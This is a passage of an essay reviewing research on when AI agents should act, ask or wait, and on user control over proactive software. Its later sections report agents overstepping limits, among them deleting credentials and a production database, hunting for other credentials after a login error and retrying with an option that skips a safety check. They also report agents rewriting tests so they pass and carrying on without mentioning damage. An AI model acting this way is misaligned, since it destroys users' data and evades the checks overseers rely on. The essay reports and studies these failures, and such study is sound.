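LookOut's designers set its default utilities, including how bad an interruption was. Users could change these values or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold still implies a judgement about utilities. For instance, a threshold of 0.9 for acting instead of waiting implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as wanted help is good. Few people would put it that way, but they might well know they want software to be "nearly certain" before it acts.

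Vendors' default settings largely determine when current coding agents act, ask or wait. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's classifier allows or blocks actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user, and manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can choose another mode, and administrators can enforce one across an organisation. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people using it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project). A vendor that sells long-running agents has its own reasons to want fewer interruptions, so its defaults may not match the preferences of the person whose files are at risk.

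The utilities in Horvitz's model also measure only outcomes for the user. If the agent invites the wrong department to a meeting, many of the people it bothers had no say in the threshold for acting.

### Letting a language model estimate the odds

LookOut recognised one kind of goal, but a general-purpose agent has to consider many things a request could mean and estimate how likely each one is. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make these estimates. The model then considers the possible answers to a question and calculates how much, on average, hearing the answer would improve its final choice. It asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

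For the lunch example, this gives the same result as Horvitz's method. At *p* = 0.4, the best choice without asking is to wait, which is worth 0.76. A correct answer would guarantee an outcome worth 1, so the question is worth 0.24. That is more than the 0.15 penalty for asking, so the software should ask.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was very high. In one test at the highest penalty, never asking scored 0 and the method scored −0.96. The language models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where mistakes matter more. The researchers set the penalty themselves and kept it the same for every question, which they acknowledge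 is a simplification.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let users set the penalties used in the calculation. In one test, a message carried no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose until the message reached twice that length. Their method, REVOIR, also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts. In a simulated household, the agent had to cook without knowing the user's preferences. With the help of examples from other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

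When a simulated user could correct a wrong answer to a factual question, REVOIR asked less and relied more on corrections. Relying on corrections makes sense for an answer on a screen, but much less sense for a message that four colleagues have already read. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications as the researchers raised their reasoning effort, so more time to think does not ensure that a model will check with the user. All of these results come from tests with simulated users, which don't get bored or annoyed unless programmed to.

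### Morae: pausing where the user has a choice

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested pauses with real people, using an agent that operates websites for blind and low-vision users. The agent grew out of a week-long field study in which four people gave an older web agent 576 tasks that it could in principle carry out. That older agent reported finishing 484 of them but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 cases, the request left something open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap products to buy, and the agent chose without asking. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of such situations, participants had not realised there were several valid options.

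These users had started every task, but they couldn't have objected to a choice they didn't know existed. Morae therefore looks for such choices at each step. It generates questions about whether the request is incomplete or several options fit, and answers them using the request, the page and its earlier actions. When it finds an open choice, it gathers any missing details the user would need, then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. If asked for the cheapest sparkling water, it might find three flavours at the same price and let the user pick.

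The researchers compared Morae with OpenAI's web agent Operator on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause:

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that required a pause | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success on tasks that required no pause | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of required pauses made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Morae was better at finding real choices but worse on tasks that had none. Four in ten of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong step, although the scoring was strict and counted a pause one step early as a mistake.

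Ten blind and low-vision people then used both agents and the one from the field study. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 with Operator, and they rated Morae higher for control over choices. They also took longer with Morae, 129 seconds compared with 87. Operator would have looked better if the study had measured only time and not whether people got what they wanted.

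Morae has no explicit utilities and either pauses or continues. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed but thought other users might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting each person choose. Peng and colleagues propose scoring each step by how much it needs a pause, with a threshold that depends on the user and the task. A payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling. These thresholds would closely resemble Horvitz's.

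### Scheduling checks over a long task

Horvitz's calculation deals with one decision at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so the value of a check depends on how many steps have passed since the last one. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025, for CHI 2026) extends the approach to whole sequences of decisions.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Participants usually checked whether the result looked right, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, corrected the faulty step, and waited while the agent redid the rest. The model estimates how long each stage takes. If the agent gets each step right with probability *a*, the chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is *aⁿ*. At 91% per step, a 12-step task has about a 32% chance of finishing without an error.

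For each possible position of the next check, the model adds up the time the check takes, the expected time to find and repair any error, and the expected time for the rest of the task. It then chooses the checks that minimise the total, working backwards from the last step so that the best schedule for the remaining steps is already calculated. The checks are further apart when confirmation is slower and closer together when diagnosis or repair is slower.

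In the main study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played the cooking game *Overcooked*. They finished in an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.54% faster than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The schedule cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Even so, 81% of participants preferred the schedule to a single check at the end.

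No group in the experiment approved every step, though the researchers' simulations suggest that doing so would take longer than following their schedule. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which probably kept people more alert than they would be with an agent that rarely failed. The model also assumes that a step is correct once the user has verified it, which in effect sets *q* to zero, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

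A more serious limitation is that the model minimizes only time. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. That is a sensible way to save time on a shopping cart, but an agent that moves a meeting could end up asking the user to confirm after all four messages have gone out. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the meeting example, such a check would have to come before the first message.

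## What changes when software starts the interaction

If users have control because they start the interaction, they should lose some of it when software starts the interaction instead. Whether they do depends on what the software does. It can observe, for example by reading the user's calendar and detecting that Thursday's meeting clashes with a flight. It can make a suggestion, such as moving the meeting to Friday. Or it can act, by moving the meeting and writing to the guests.

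A rule that nothing happens until the user clicks usually covers only the assistant's actions, so an assistant could follow it perfectly while reading everything on the screen. The user can ignore a suggestion, but can't reverse the disclosure once the software has read a private email or colleagues have seen a message.

### A chat that opens the conversation

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) compared two chat assistants for a content feed, the stream of posts that a social media app selects for each user. All 28 participants first tried a plain feed and a feed with a search box. Half of them then used a chat panel that displayed "How can I help you?" and waited. The other half used RED-REC, which started the interaction itself. Each feed was deliberately lopsided, with about 80% of its posts from two or three categories, such as food and fashion.

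After someone scrolled past about 20 posts, RED-REC displayed a floating button. It then described the feed, offered three or four clickable options, such as seeing more travel posts, and asked at most one follow-up question.

Participants rated their control at 5.14 out of 7 with RED-REC and 4.89 with the chat that waited for the user to start. The difference was small (0.25 standard deviations) and not statistically significant (p = .51), but with only 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published means and standard deviations runs from about half a point less control with RED-REC to one point more, so a large loss of perceived control is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

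RED-REC also left the important step to the user. "Nothing changes until the user clicks," Xie and Qi write, and even then the software replaced only 20–30% of the posts at each refresh. They say the analysis of the feed began only when the user tapped the button. The user therefore started everything except the invitation and the observation. The software used records of how long people lingered on posts, and one person in an earlier trial was surprised that it had detected their pauses on travel content.

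The two chats differed in who spoke first, but only RED-REC offered ready-made options. Its users reported more agency (5.43 compared with 4.07), but one of the three questions behind that score was whether they understood why the system recommended its content, which RED-REC had just partly explained. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same explanation and options and change only who opened the panel.

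Still, the chat that waited for users to open it had a weakness. Seven users, half the group, didn't open it in the first five minutes. Four of them later said they hadn't known what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. People with RED-REC looked at posts from 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 for the other group. The right to start an action is of little use to people who can't put their request into words, much as Morae's users couldn't object to choices they didn't know existed.

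### Unrequested help as a threat

People may dislike unrequested help even when they are free to refuse it. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether such help produces self-threat, the feeling that something challenges one's view of oneself as competent and independent. In two experiments, full-time workers in the United States read a short scenario and imagined themselves in it.

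In the first experiment, 761 people imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked for help, and others read that a message had popped up saying "let me help you with this". The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence" and said how willing they would be to accept the help.

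The second experiment, with 571 people, used an imaginary PowerPoint assistant. It either responded to a request, offered to help and waited for an answer, or announced that it had already drafted a presentation from the user's data. In both experiments, higher scores mean more threat or more willingness:

| Help in the scenario | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
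| Colleague, unrequested | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unrequested | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PowerPoint assistant, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PowerPoint assistant, offered unasked | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PowerPoint assistant, draft delivered unasked | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening than requested help in every comparison, but the difference was much smaller for AI than for people. Harari and Amir report partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains once other factors are set aside. Whether the help was requested explained about 6.9% of the variation when the helper was a colleague and 0.8% when it was ChatGPT. The effect was smaller for ChatGPT partly because people found its help more threatening than a colleague's even when they had asked for it. In the second experiment, the type of help explained 2.2%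 of the variation.

The small difference in threat between offering help and delivering it was not reliable (p = .518). Harari and Amir conclude that a confirmation step may do little to make unrequested help feel less threatening. That seems fair as a claim about feelings, but the two scenarios differ greatly in how much control the user has. The assistant that offered help was still waiting for the user to upload the data, while the one that delivered a draft had already used it, a difference that a question about competence can't measure.

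The scenarios also varied in tone, because the assistant that delivered the draft said it "took the liberty" of helping. A presentation also reflects on a person's competence in a way that a feed of food photographs doesn't. This may partly explain why RED-REC's users welcomed software that acted first, while office workers found it mildly threatening. No one in either experiment used a real assistant, so the results show how people expect to react, and repeated use could change that in either direction.

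### Two weeks with an agent that checks in

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when an agent keeps contacting them. Twelve graduate students spent 14 days with PITCH, a planning coach in Slack. At times the students had chosen, it messaged them every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone. This produced 336 conversations.

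Five students sent PITCH unprompted progress reports, including the "having lunch now" of the title. Ten followed at least one of its suggestions, and 11 rejected at least one. In 39% of the refusals, students explained their circumstances, as if to a person.

PITCH sometimes kept making suggestions after students pushed back. One student wrote that they didn't like to break their flow and asked it not to generalise about productivity. It replied by suggesting that they schedule a break. When another student was unwell, it proposed distraction-free work for later, when they felt better. Students both refused and agreed more often with a pushier version of PITCH, which pursued a different specific goal each day, such as mindfulness or focused work. Refusals made up 3.7% of what they wrote to that version and 1.2% of what they wrote to a version with a fixed, general goal. They also agreed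 to more of its suggestions (10.5% compared with 6.6%).

The students could reject any suggestion but had trouble changing the subject. Their most effective way to end a conversation was not to reply, and 109 of the 336 conversations (32.4%) ended with an unanswered message from PITCH. This worked because PITCH could only send messages. If a student ignored its suggestion to take a break, nothing happened, whereas an agent with access to the calendar could have booked the break anyway.

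### Separate controls for watching and speaking

Many assistants offer a single setting for how proactive they are. Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) split that setting into three in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*. Their browser extension, SpotMe, helps people explore a page of charts and tables. It can use screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, it sends the previous 30 seconds of this data to a language model, which decides whether to stay silent, ask if the user wants help, or give help directly.

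Users choose which of the three inputs SpotMe may use. They also limit how much initiative it takes: Assist allows all three responses, Ask allows only a question or silence, and Silence rules out any unrequested message. Finally, they can control eight types of support, such as help with finding a table or interpreting a pattern.

A program outside the model enforces these limits. If the user turns off speech, the program removes speech from the input before the model receives it. After the model decides, the program checks the decision against the ceiling and the permitted types of support. This is firmer control than written instructions to a model, such as the rules that Gemini CLI listed as active before its agent deleted a branch.

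Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore public data on fatal police use of force in the United States, then chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven chose Assist, four chose Ask, two chose Silence, and three said it would depend on the situation. Nine kept all three inputs on, but four of these nine chose Ask or Silence, so they were content for SpotMe to monitor all three inputs as long as it intervened less than it would under Assist.

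One user wanted the agent to keep "observing, digesting, processing everything" silently, so it would already have the background when they asked for help. But they also wanted it to speak up if it was badly misreading the data, and to ignore private conversation if their husband came into the room. Neither SpotMe's settings nor a rule about who goes first could express these exceptions.

Some participants first took SpotMe's silence for a delay or thought it was waiting for a question. To explain its silences, Khan and colleagues had added a panel that listed moments when SpotMe had considered helping and decided against it, with its reasons. All 16 participants said the panel helped them understand SpotMe's decisions, though several disagreed with particular ones. One wanted to tell it "Don't stay silent next time", but the panel had no button for that.

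Participants were more wary of some kinds of help than others. One turned off interpretation because it felt "kind of risky" to have an AI tell them what to think about the patterns. Another worried that a suggestion to look at a particular state could set an agenda, but kept such suggestions on. RED-REC could also set an agenda, because its users chose freely but among options the software had written. They could also type their own request, though in the first round 13 of the 14 only clicked options.

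Because each participant spent about 90 minutes with SpotMe on a researcher's computer, these choices may not carry over to everyday use. A public dashboard has much less to hide than a personal inbox. Every session also began with all inputs on and the ceiling at Assist, which may have nudged people to keep those settings.

### What the studies could measure

None of these systems could do much harm by going first:

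| System | What the software started | What it left to the user | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED-REC | An invitation to change the feed | Any change to the feed | Ratings, browsing and typing |
| Imaginary office assistants | An offer of help or a finished draft | Whether to use the help | Self-threat and willingness to accept help |
| PITCH | Two conversations a day | Everything in the day's plan | What people wrote back |
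| SpotMe | Watching, questions and advice | Every click on the dashboard | Chosen settings, ratings and interviews |

The evidence therefore mostly concerns perceived control and other reactions. To measure effective control, researchers would need an assistant that sometimes takes unwanted actions without waiting for a click. They could then compare how many of these actions people stop when the assistant starts the task with how many they stop when they start it themselves.

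Standard questionnaires make the gap harder to notice. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers validated common usability scales only on systems that wait for the user. Evaluations with these scales often overlook whether people feel in control of unsolicited actions and consent to them. The paper also criticizes the use of "proactive" for everything from simple reminders to software that pursues a goal by itself. Readers can then easily mistake a reassuring result about reminders for one about agents that act.

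### Settings that do nothing

People's ratings of control can differ from their effective control, which makes the ratings an imperfect stand-in. Experiments show this with placebo controls, which look functional but don't do what they are labeled as doing. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. This complicates Shneiderman's argument that control makes people willing to accept responsibility, because these people accepted responsibility without having control.

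*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 adults across the United States. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, and others had an identical-looking slider that only showed different parts of a shuffled feed. Using the fake slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. The real slider's estimated effect was no larger, but the plausible range for each effect included zero.

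Participants chose whether to use the slider, and only 64 of the 226 people with the fake one did. People who like to take charge may be more likely both to use a slider and to feel in control. Hsu and colleagues adjusted for a measure of this tendency, but such an adjustment is never perfect.

They also found a much smaller effect on satisfaction than the earlier study did. The largest difference between any two conditions was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with roughly one point in 2018. This may be because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider was useful for bringing up new ones.

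Meaningless choices don't always fool people. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which a choice that didn't improve people's chances of getting the outcome they preferred rarely made them feel more likely to get it. The experiments didn't test whether people feel in control of a feed, but they are a good reason not to assume that users are easily deceived in general. It is safer to conclude that how a control makes people feel is weak evidence of whether it works. A click that starts an agent could likewise leave someone feeling in charge of steps they know nothing about.

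### Triggers written weeks in advance

With scheduled and event-triggered agents, it is hard to say whether the user or the software started the interaction. Suppose a user writes, "Every weekday at eight, check my calendar for clashes, move whatever needs moving and tell everyone." In 12 weeks, this one instruction starts 60 runs. If the agent finds one clash in each of six runs and takes eight actions to fix each clash, as in the earlier meeting example, it performs 48 actions without further input from the user.

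The user doesn't perform these actions, and approves them only if the agent stops to ask during each run. The actions are user-initiated only on the loosest reading, where starting the task is enough, and only if "the task" means the whole arrangement rather than each morning's run. Calling a system proactive doesn't establish whether its interactions are user-initiated in this sense. Abbas and colleagues call PITCH proactive because it opens every conversation, but it did so at times its users had set, so on the loosest reading they initiated every check-in.

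The loosest reading, which counts a trigger written months ago as user initiation, stretches the idea too far. Someone who asks an agent to move a meeting today knows which meeting they mean and roughly who will attend, but someone who wrote a trigger in September can't know what it will apply to in December. They may have handed the project to a colleague by then, and the agent would still move the project's meetings. The agent would then fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because its behaviour would no longer respond to the user's reasons.

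The scheduled programs that Shneiderman accepted repeat the same steps each time. An agent repeats only the instruction and may choose different steps on each run, so a user who knows when it will run may still be unable to predict what it will do.

With an event trigger, the user may not be able to predict even when the agent will run. If the instruction is "whenever a guest declines, find a new date and tell everyone", the timing depends on the guests. In Anthropic's example of an hourly check for bug reports, the agent runs on a schedule, but its work comes from whoever posts in the feedback channel. A stranger's message could set an agent to work with the user's permissions while the user is asleep.

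Users could stop a conversation with PITCH by ignoring it, but a scheduled agent that acts will carry on if ignored. A designer could have the agent announce each run and wait for approval, so that silence counts as refusal, or have it go ahead unless the user objects, so that silence counts as consent. If people ignored these notices as often as they ignored PITCH's last messages, this choice would determine whether about a third of the runs went ahead. The true rate could be quite different, since many of PITCH's conversations may have reached their natural end.

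Standing rules also commit users in advance, but a trigger causes an action as well as permitting it. An expiry date would help, like the time limits in the permissions ledger that Tang and colleagues propose. If the calendar instruction lapsed after four weeks, the user could check which meetings the agent had moved and whom it had told before deciding whether to renew it.

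## How one request becomes many actions

A request typed a minute ago can have effects the user never foresaw, just as a trigger written months earlier can. When the user only starts the task, the agent has to decide everything the request left open. It fills in missing details, chooses what to act on, and looks for ways around obstacles.

Careful wording helps only up to a point. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out that a request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to settle borderline cases, and that new sub-goals emerge during the work. Some decisions also depend on facts about the user that even a perfect model couldn't work out from the request.

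### Details, targets and obstacles

In the meeting example, the user never said what time on Friday. An agent might keep the same hour, take the first free slot or ask, depending partly on the model. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, with another model playing the user. Most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often filled gaps without saying so. A user who relies on public transport might book a place to stay before discovering that the travel plan assumed a car.

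These habits stayed recognisable from one set of tasks to another, so users could learn them with practice. Asking a model about its habits is unreliable, because models' descriptions matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 traits. Knowing one model doesn't always help users predict another in the same family, since Claude Opus and Claude Haiku behaved quite differently.

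The agent also has to choose its targets. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this kind of guesswork on 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch. They wrote each request in 32 versions but kept the files and the correct action the same. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. Across five pairings of agent and model, the agent hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

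Three-quarters of the versions left the target uncertain, and the agents ran without permission prompts, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests. It is more worrying that the agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs of serious consequences, which would make a careful person slow down.

Agents also resort to guesswork when they meet obstacles. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by leaving the permitted scope. Their rates of staying within scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in ordinary work. One agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and retried with an option that skipped the check.

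Suppose the meeting agent runs into trouble too:

| What the agent does | Could the user have predicted it? |
|---|---|
| Moves a meeting to Friday | Yes, the request says so |
| Chooses ten o'clock | They could predict that it would choose a time, but not which |
| Picks one of two Thursday meetings | Only if they remember that there are two |
| Finds the usual room taken and books another | Only if they know the room is taken |
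| Cancels a colleague's booking to free the room | Hardly |

Once the agent fills in a detail, the user can no longer predict its exact action but can still predict the kind of action. When the agent meets an obstacle, the user can't predict even that, because the next step depends on something the user may not have known when making the request. Small uncertainties also compound. A user who can predict each of four independent choices with 80% accuracy will predict all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

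### Misunderstanding, misjudged reach and overreach

An agent that moves the wrong Thursday meeting has misunderstood the request. If it moves the right one without realising that this will shift every later meeting in a weekly series, it has misjudged the effects of the change. If it cancels a colleague's booking to get a room for the meeting, it has overreached, even if it understood both the request and the effects.

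A question at the start can clear up a misunderstanding. It helps less when the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, because the user may not know about the weekly series either. In that case, a person or a system has to check the effects.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them and shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, they saw the changes as part of the goal. Better information seems to help when an agent misjudges how much a command will affect, but an agent that considers an extra deletion useful needs a limit on what it can do.

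*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overreach on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder containing two project files, two junk files and the only copy of some important credentials. Three of the four agent products deleted the credentials. In one run, Claude Code deleted all five files.

Claude Code overreached less often when the request said what it could touch. In 76 scenarios that the researchers chose by hand, removing that passage raised the overreach rate from 0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In a larger set that also varied other features, the 17.1-point increase shrank to 2.6 points, so it's hard to say how much a clear boundary helps in general.

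The program around the model mattered more. On the same requests, Sonnet 4.6 overreached about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands (27.7% of runs versus 1.1%). Claude Code ran with its permission checks off, while OpenHands tends to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so its caution doesn't seem to have hurt its performance much.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of mistake an agent made. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS. Ji and colleagues treat the case as an underspecified instruction, because the user meant the agent to act only in the test environment but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. Qu and colleagues count it as overreach. It could also be misjudged reach, if the agent mistook a live resource for a test one.

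### An analysis of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issue pages, where people report software problems, provided 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They developed their categories by hand from 100 reports, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

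Only 158 reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 point out a weakness without a demonstrated impact. Many reports have more than one cause, so the counts below overlap:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main forms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Action that didn't match the user's intent (130), instructions not followed (56) |
| Program around the model | 218 | Safeguards that failed (147), rules that didn't fit the task (130) |
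| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), prompts that told the user too little (31) |

The 130 mismatched actions include 76 with the wrong goal, such as deleting files the user wanted to archive. In 50, the agent went too far, for example by searching the whole home folder for a file in one project. In 27, it misused a tool, as when a badly quoted command wiped a drive. These groups only roughly match misunderstanding, overreach and misjudged reach, since "wrong goal" also covers agents that rewrote a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In 21 reports, material the agent read redirected it.

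In most of the 105 reports counted under user review, the problem was that the user had let actions through without reviewing them. Twenty-five of the reports involved uninformative prompts alone, and six involved both uninformative prompts and automatic approval.

Complaints can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody counted the tasks that went well in the same period. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users more inclined to complain in public. When someone reads a prompt and refuses a deletion, there is usually nothing to report, so the 105 cases can't be used to estimate how often review works. In 83% of the reports that made clear when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. This share is probably too high, since people who never notice a missing file don't complain about it.

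The reports are better evidence of what can go wrong and how badly. Data was permanently lost in 40% of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover it. Of the agents whose reaction was known, 68% carried on as if nothing had happened, so a user who relied on the final message would often have missed the damage.

### How well people predict software

Shneiderman warned in 1997 that unpredictable interfaces would disorient users. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested how much predictability matters compared with accuracy. They gave a version of Microsoft Word a toolbar that held copies of eight buttons and changed as people worked, then asked 23 people to find and click a series of buttons.

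In the predictable version, it held the eight buttons the person had used most recently. In the unpredictable version, it changed at random. The researchers fixed the sequence so that the toolbar contained the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. Everyone tried all four combinations:

| Toolbar | Feeling of control (out of 7) | Time for the task set |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 3.19 | 196 seconds |
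| Predictable, 50% accurate | 4.41 | 199 seconds |
| Random, 70% accurate | 4.27 | 176 seconds |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 5.05 | 177 seconds |

Predictability and accuracy both made people feel more in control, but only accuracy made them faster and led them to use the toolbar more. The random toolbar at 70% accuracy gave nearly the same feeling of control as the predictable one at 50%. People can apparently feel in control of software they can't predict if it is right often enough. Some participants thought the random toolbar was trying to guess what they needed.

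This counts against Shneiderman's view, at least for toolbars. After a wrong guess, participants had wasted only a glance and could still find the ordinary buttons in their usual place. When an agent guesses wrong about who "everyone" is, it has already sent the message, so 70% accuracy would be far too low.

In a more recent experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make nine economic decisions for themselves. Participants then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

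In one problem, people could bet any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling the amount bet. They bet 32 tokens on average and expected the AI to bet 36. The AI bet 12. When people could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger, they gave 27 and expected the AI to give 32, but it gave 49. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

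Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would bet about 3.7 more. The researchers found no evidence that people with more AI experience predicted better.

GPT-4o is now an old model, the decisions involved no tools, and the AI had no information about the person it was choosing for. Newer models may well behave more as people expect. He and his colleagues think people's tendency to project their own preferences onto AI is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. In their theoretical model, this tendency leads people to delegate too much. If people also overestimate how much the AI resembles humans, a better-aligned AI can leave them worse off, because they respond by delegating decisions they would do better to keep.

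Studies of agents with tools offer less direct evidence. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students gave the agent OpenClaw five tasks and, after each one, rated how well they had understood what it would do before it acted. The average for planning a schedule was 3.75 out of 5, yet 8 of the 20 were surprised that the agent had also written a file to their folder. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* generally didn't know what to expect when they sent a request. Some hesitated to send one in case the agent produced far more than they needed, which the researchers call "prompt gambling". Participants learned how the agents behaved mainly from the results. Neither study asked people to predict an agent's actions and then compared the predictions with the log.

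### Permission and intention

Suppose a user's calendar holds 40 events and their address book 300 people. An agent with permission to edit events and send messages can change all 40 events and message all 300 people, even if the user meant it to change one event and message four people. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) calls this kind of failure an intent-tool mismatch, in which the agent's standing permissions allow an action that the user's current request does not authorise.

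A user can also want something the agent isn't allowed to do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent, which can't let each customer's wishes determine what it may do. A customer may sincerely want a refund that the company doesn't allow.

Software can check permissions far more reliably than intentions. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) points out that a system can predict whether a purchase will exceed a budget and later confirm whether it did, but has no equivalent way to confirm that the user wanted the purchase. The user's feedback depends partly on how things turned out. Someone might be pleased with a Friday meeting because everybody came, even though they would have objected to the time beforehand. The paper therefore treats any judgement that an action matches the user's intent as an estimate, and suggests showing users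 how confident the system is. Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm caused by several permitted steps together.

Among the 21 systems they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found none in use that judged actions against the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode seems to contradict this finding, because its classifier checks whether the user's messages authorise each action it reviews. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 routine actions but let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

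In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as consent to a forced push, which can overwrite a project's history, although the user hadn't mentioned one.

A user who explicitly tells an agent to do something may not have authorised it to do so without review. One task in *Assistant or Actor?* was to have the agent draft and send an email to a professor. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One acknowledged telling the agent to send it, but still wanted a safeguard to prevent "final actions like sending the email" before a person had reviewed it.

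## Approving every action

The students who told an agent to email a professor, and then wished it had stopped for confirmation, wanted per-action approval. Under this arrangement, the agent must show a permission prompt and get the user's consent before every action, or every action of a certain kind. It is the strictest arrangement now in wide use, short of doing the work by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as the coding agent's usual setting, in which "every file write and bash command asks for approval" (bash is a program that runs typed commands). Anthropic called this a safe default, but in August 2026 it published evidence that people catch far fewer dangerous commands this way than that description suggests.

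### What the user has to do at each prompt

Suppose the meeting agent asks to send the new date to an address called "project-all". To stop this mistake, the user has to notice what the prompt says, understand that the address reaches the whole department, believe the message will really go there, care enough to interrupt the job, and click "refuse". These steps come from a model of how people respond to warnings, which *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) applied to phone apps. A failure at any step lets the message through. If a user managed each of the five steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would stop about 59% of such messages.

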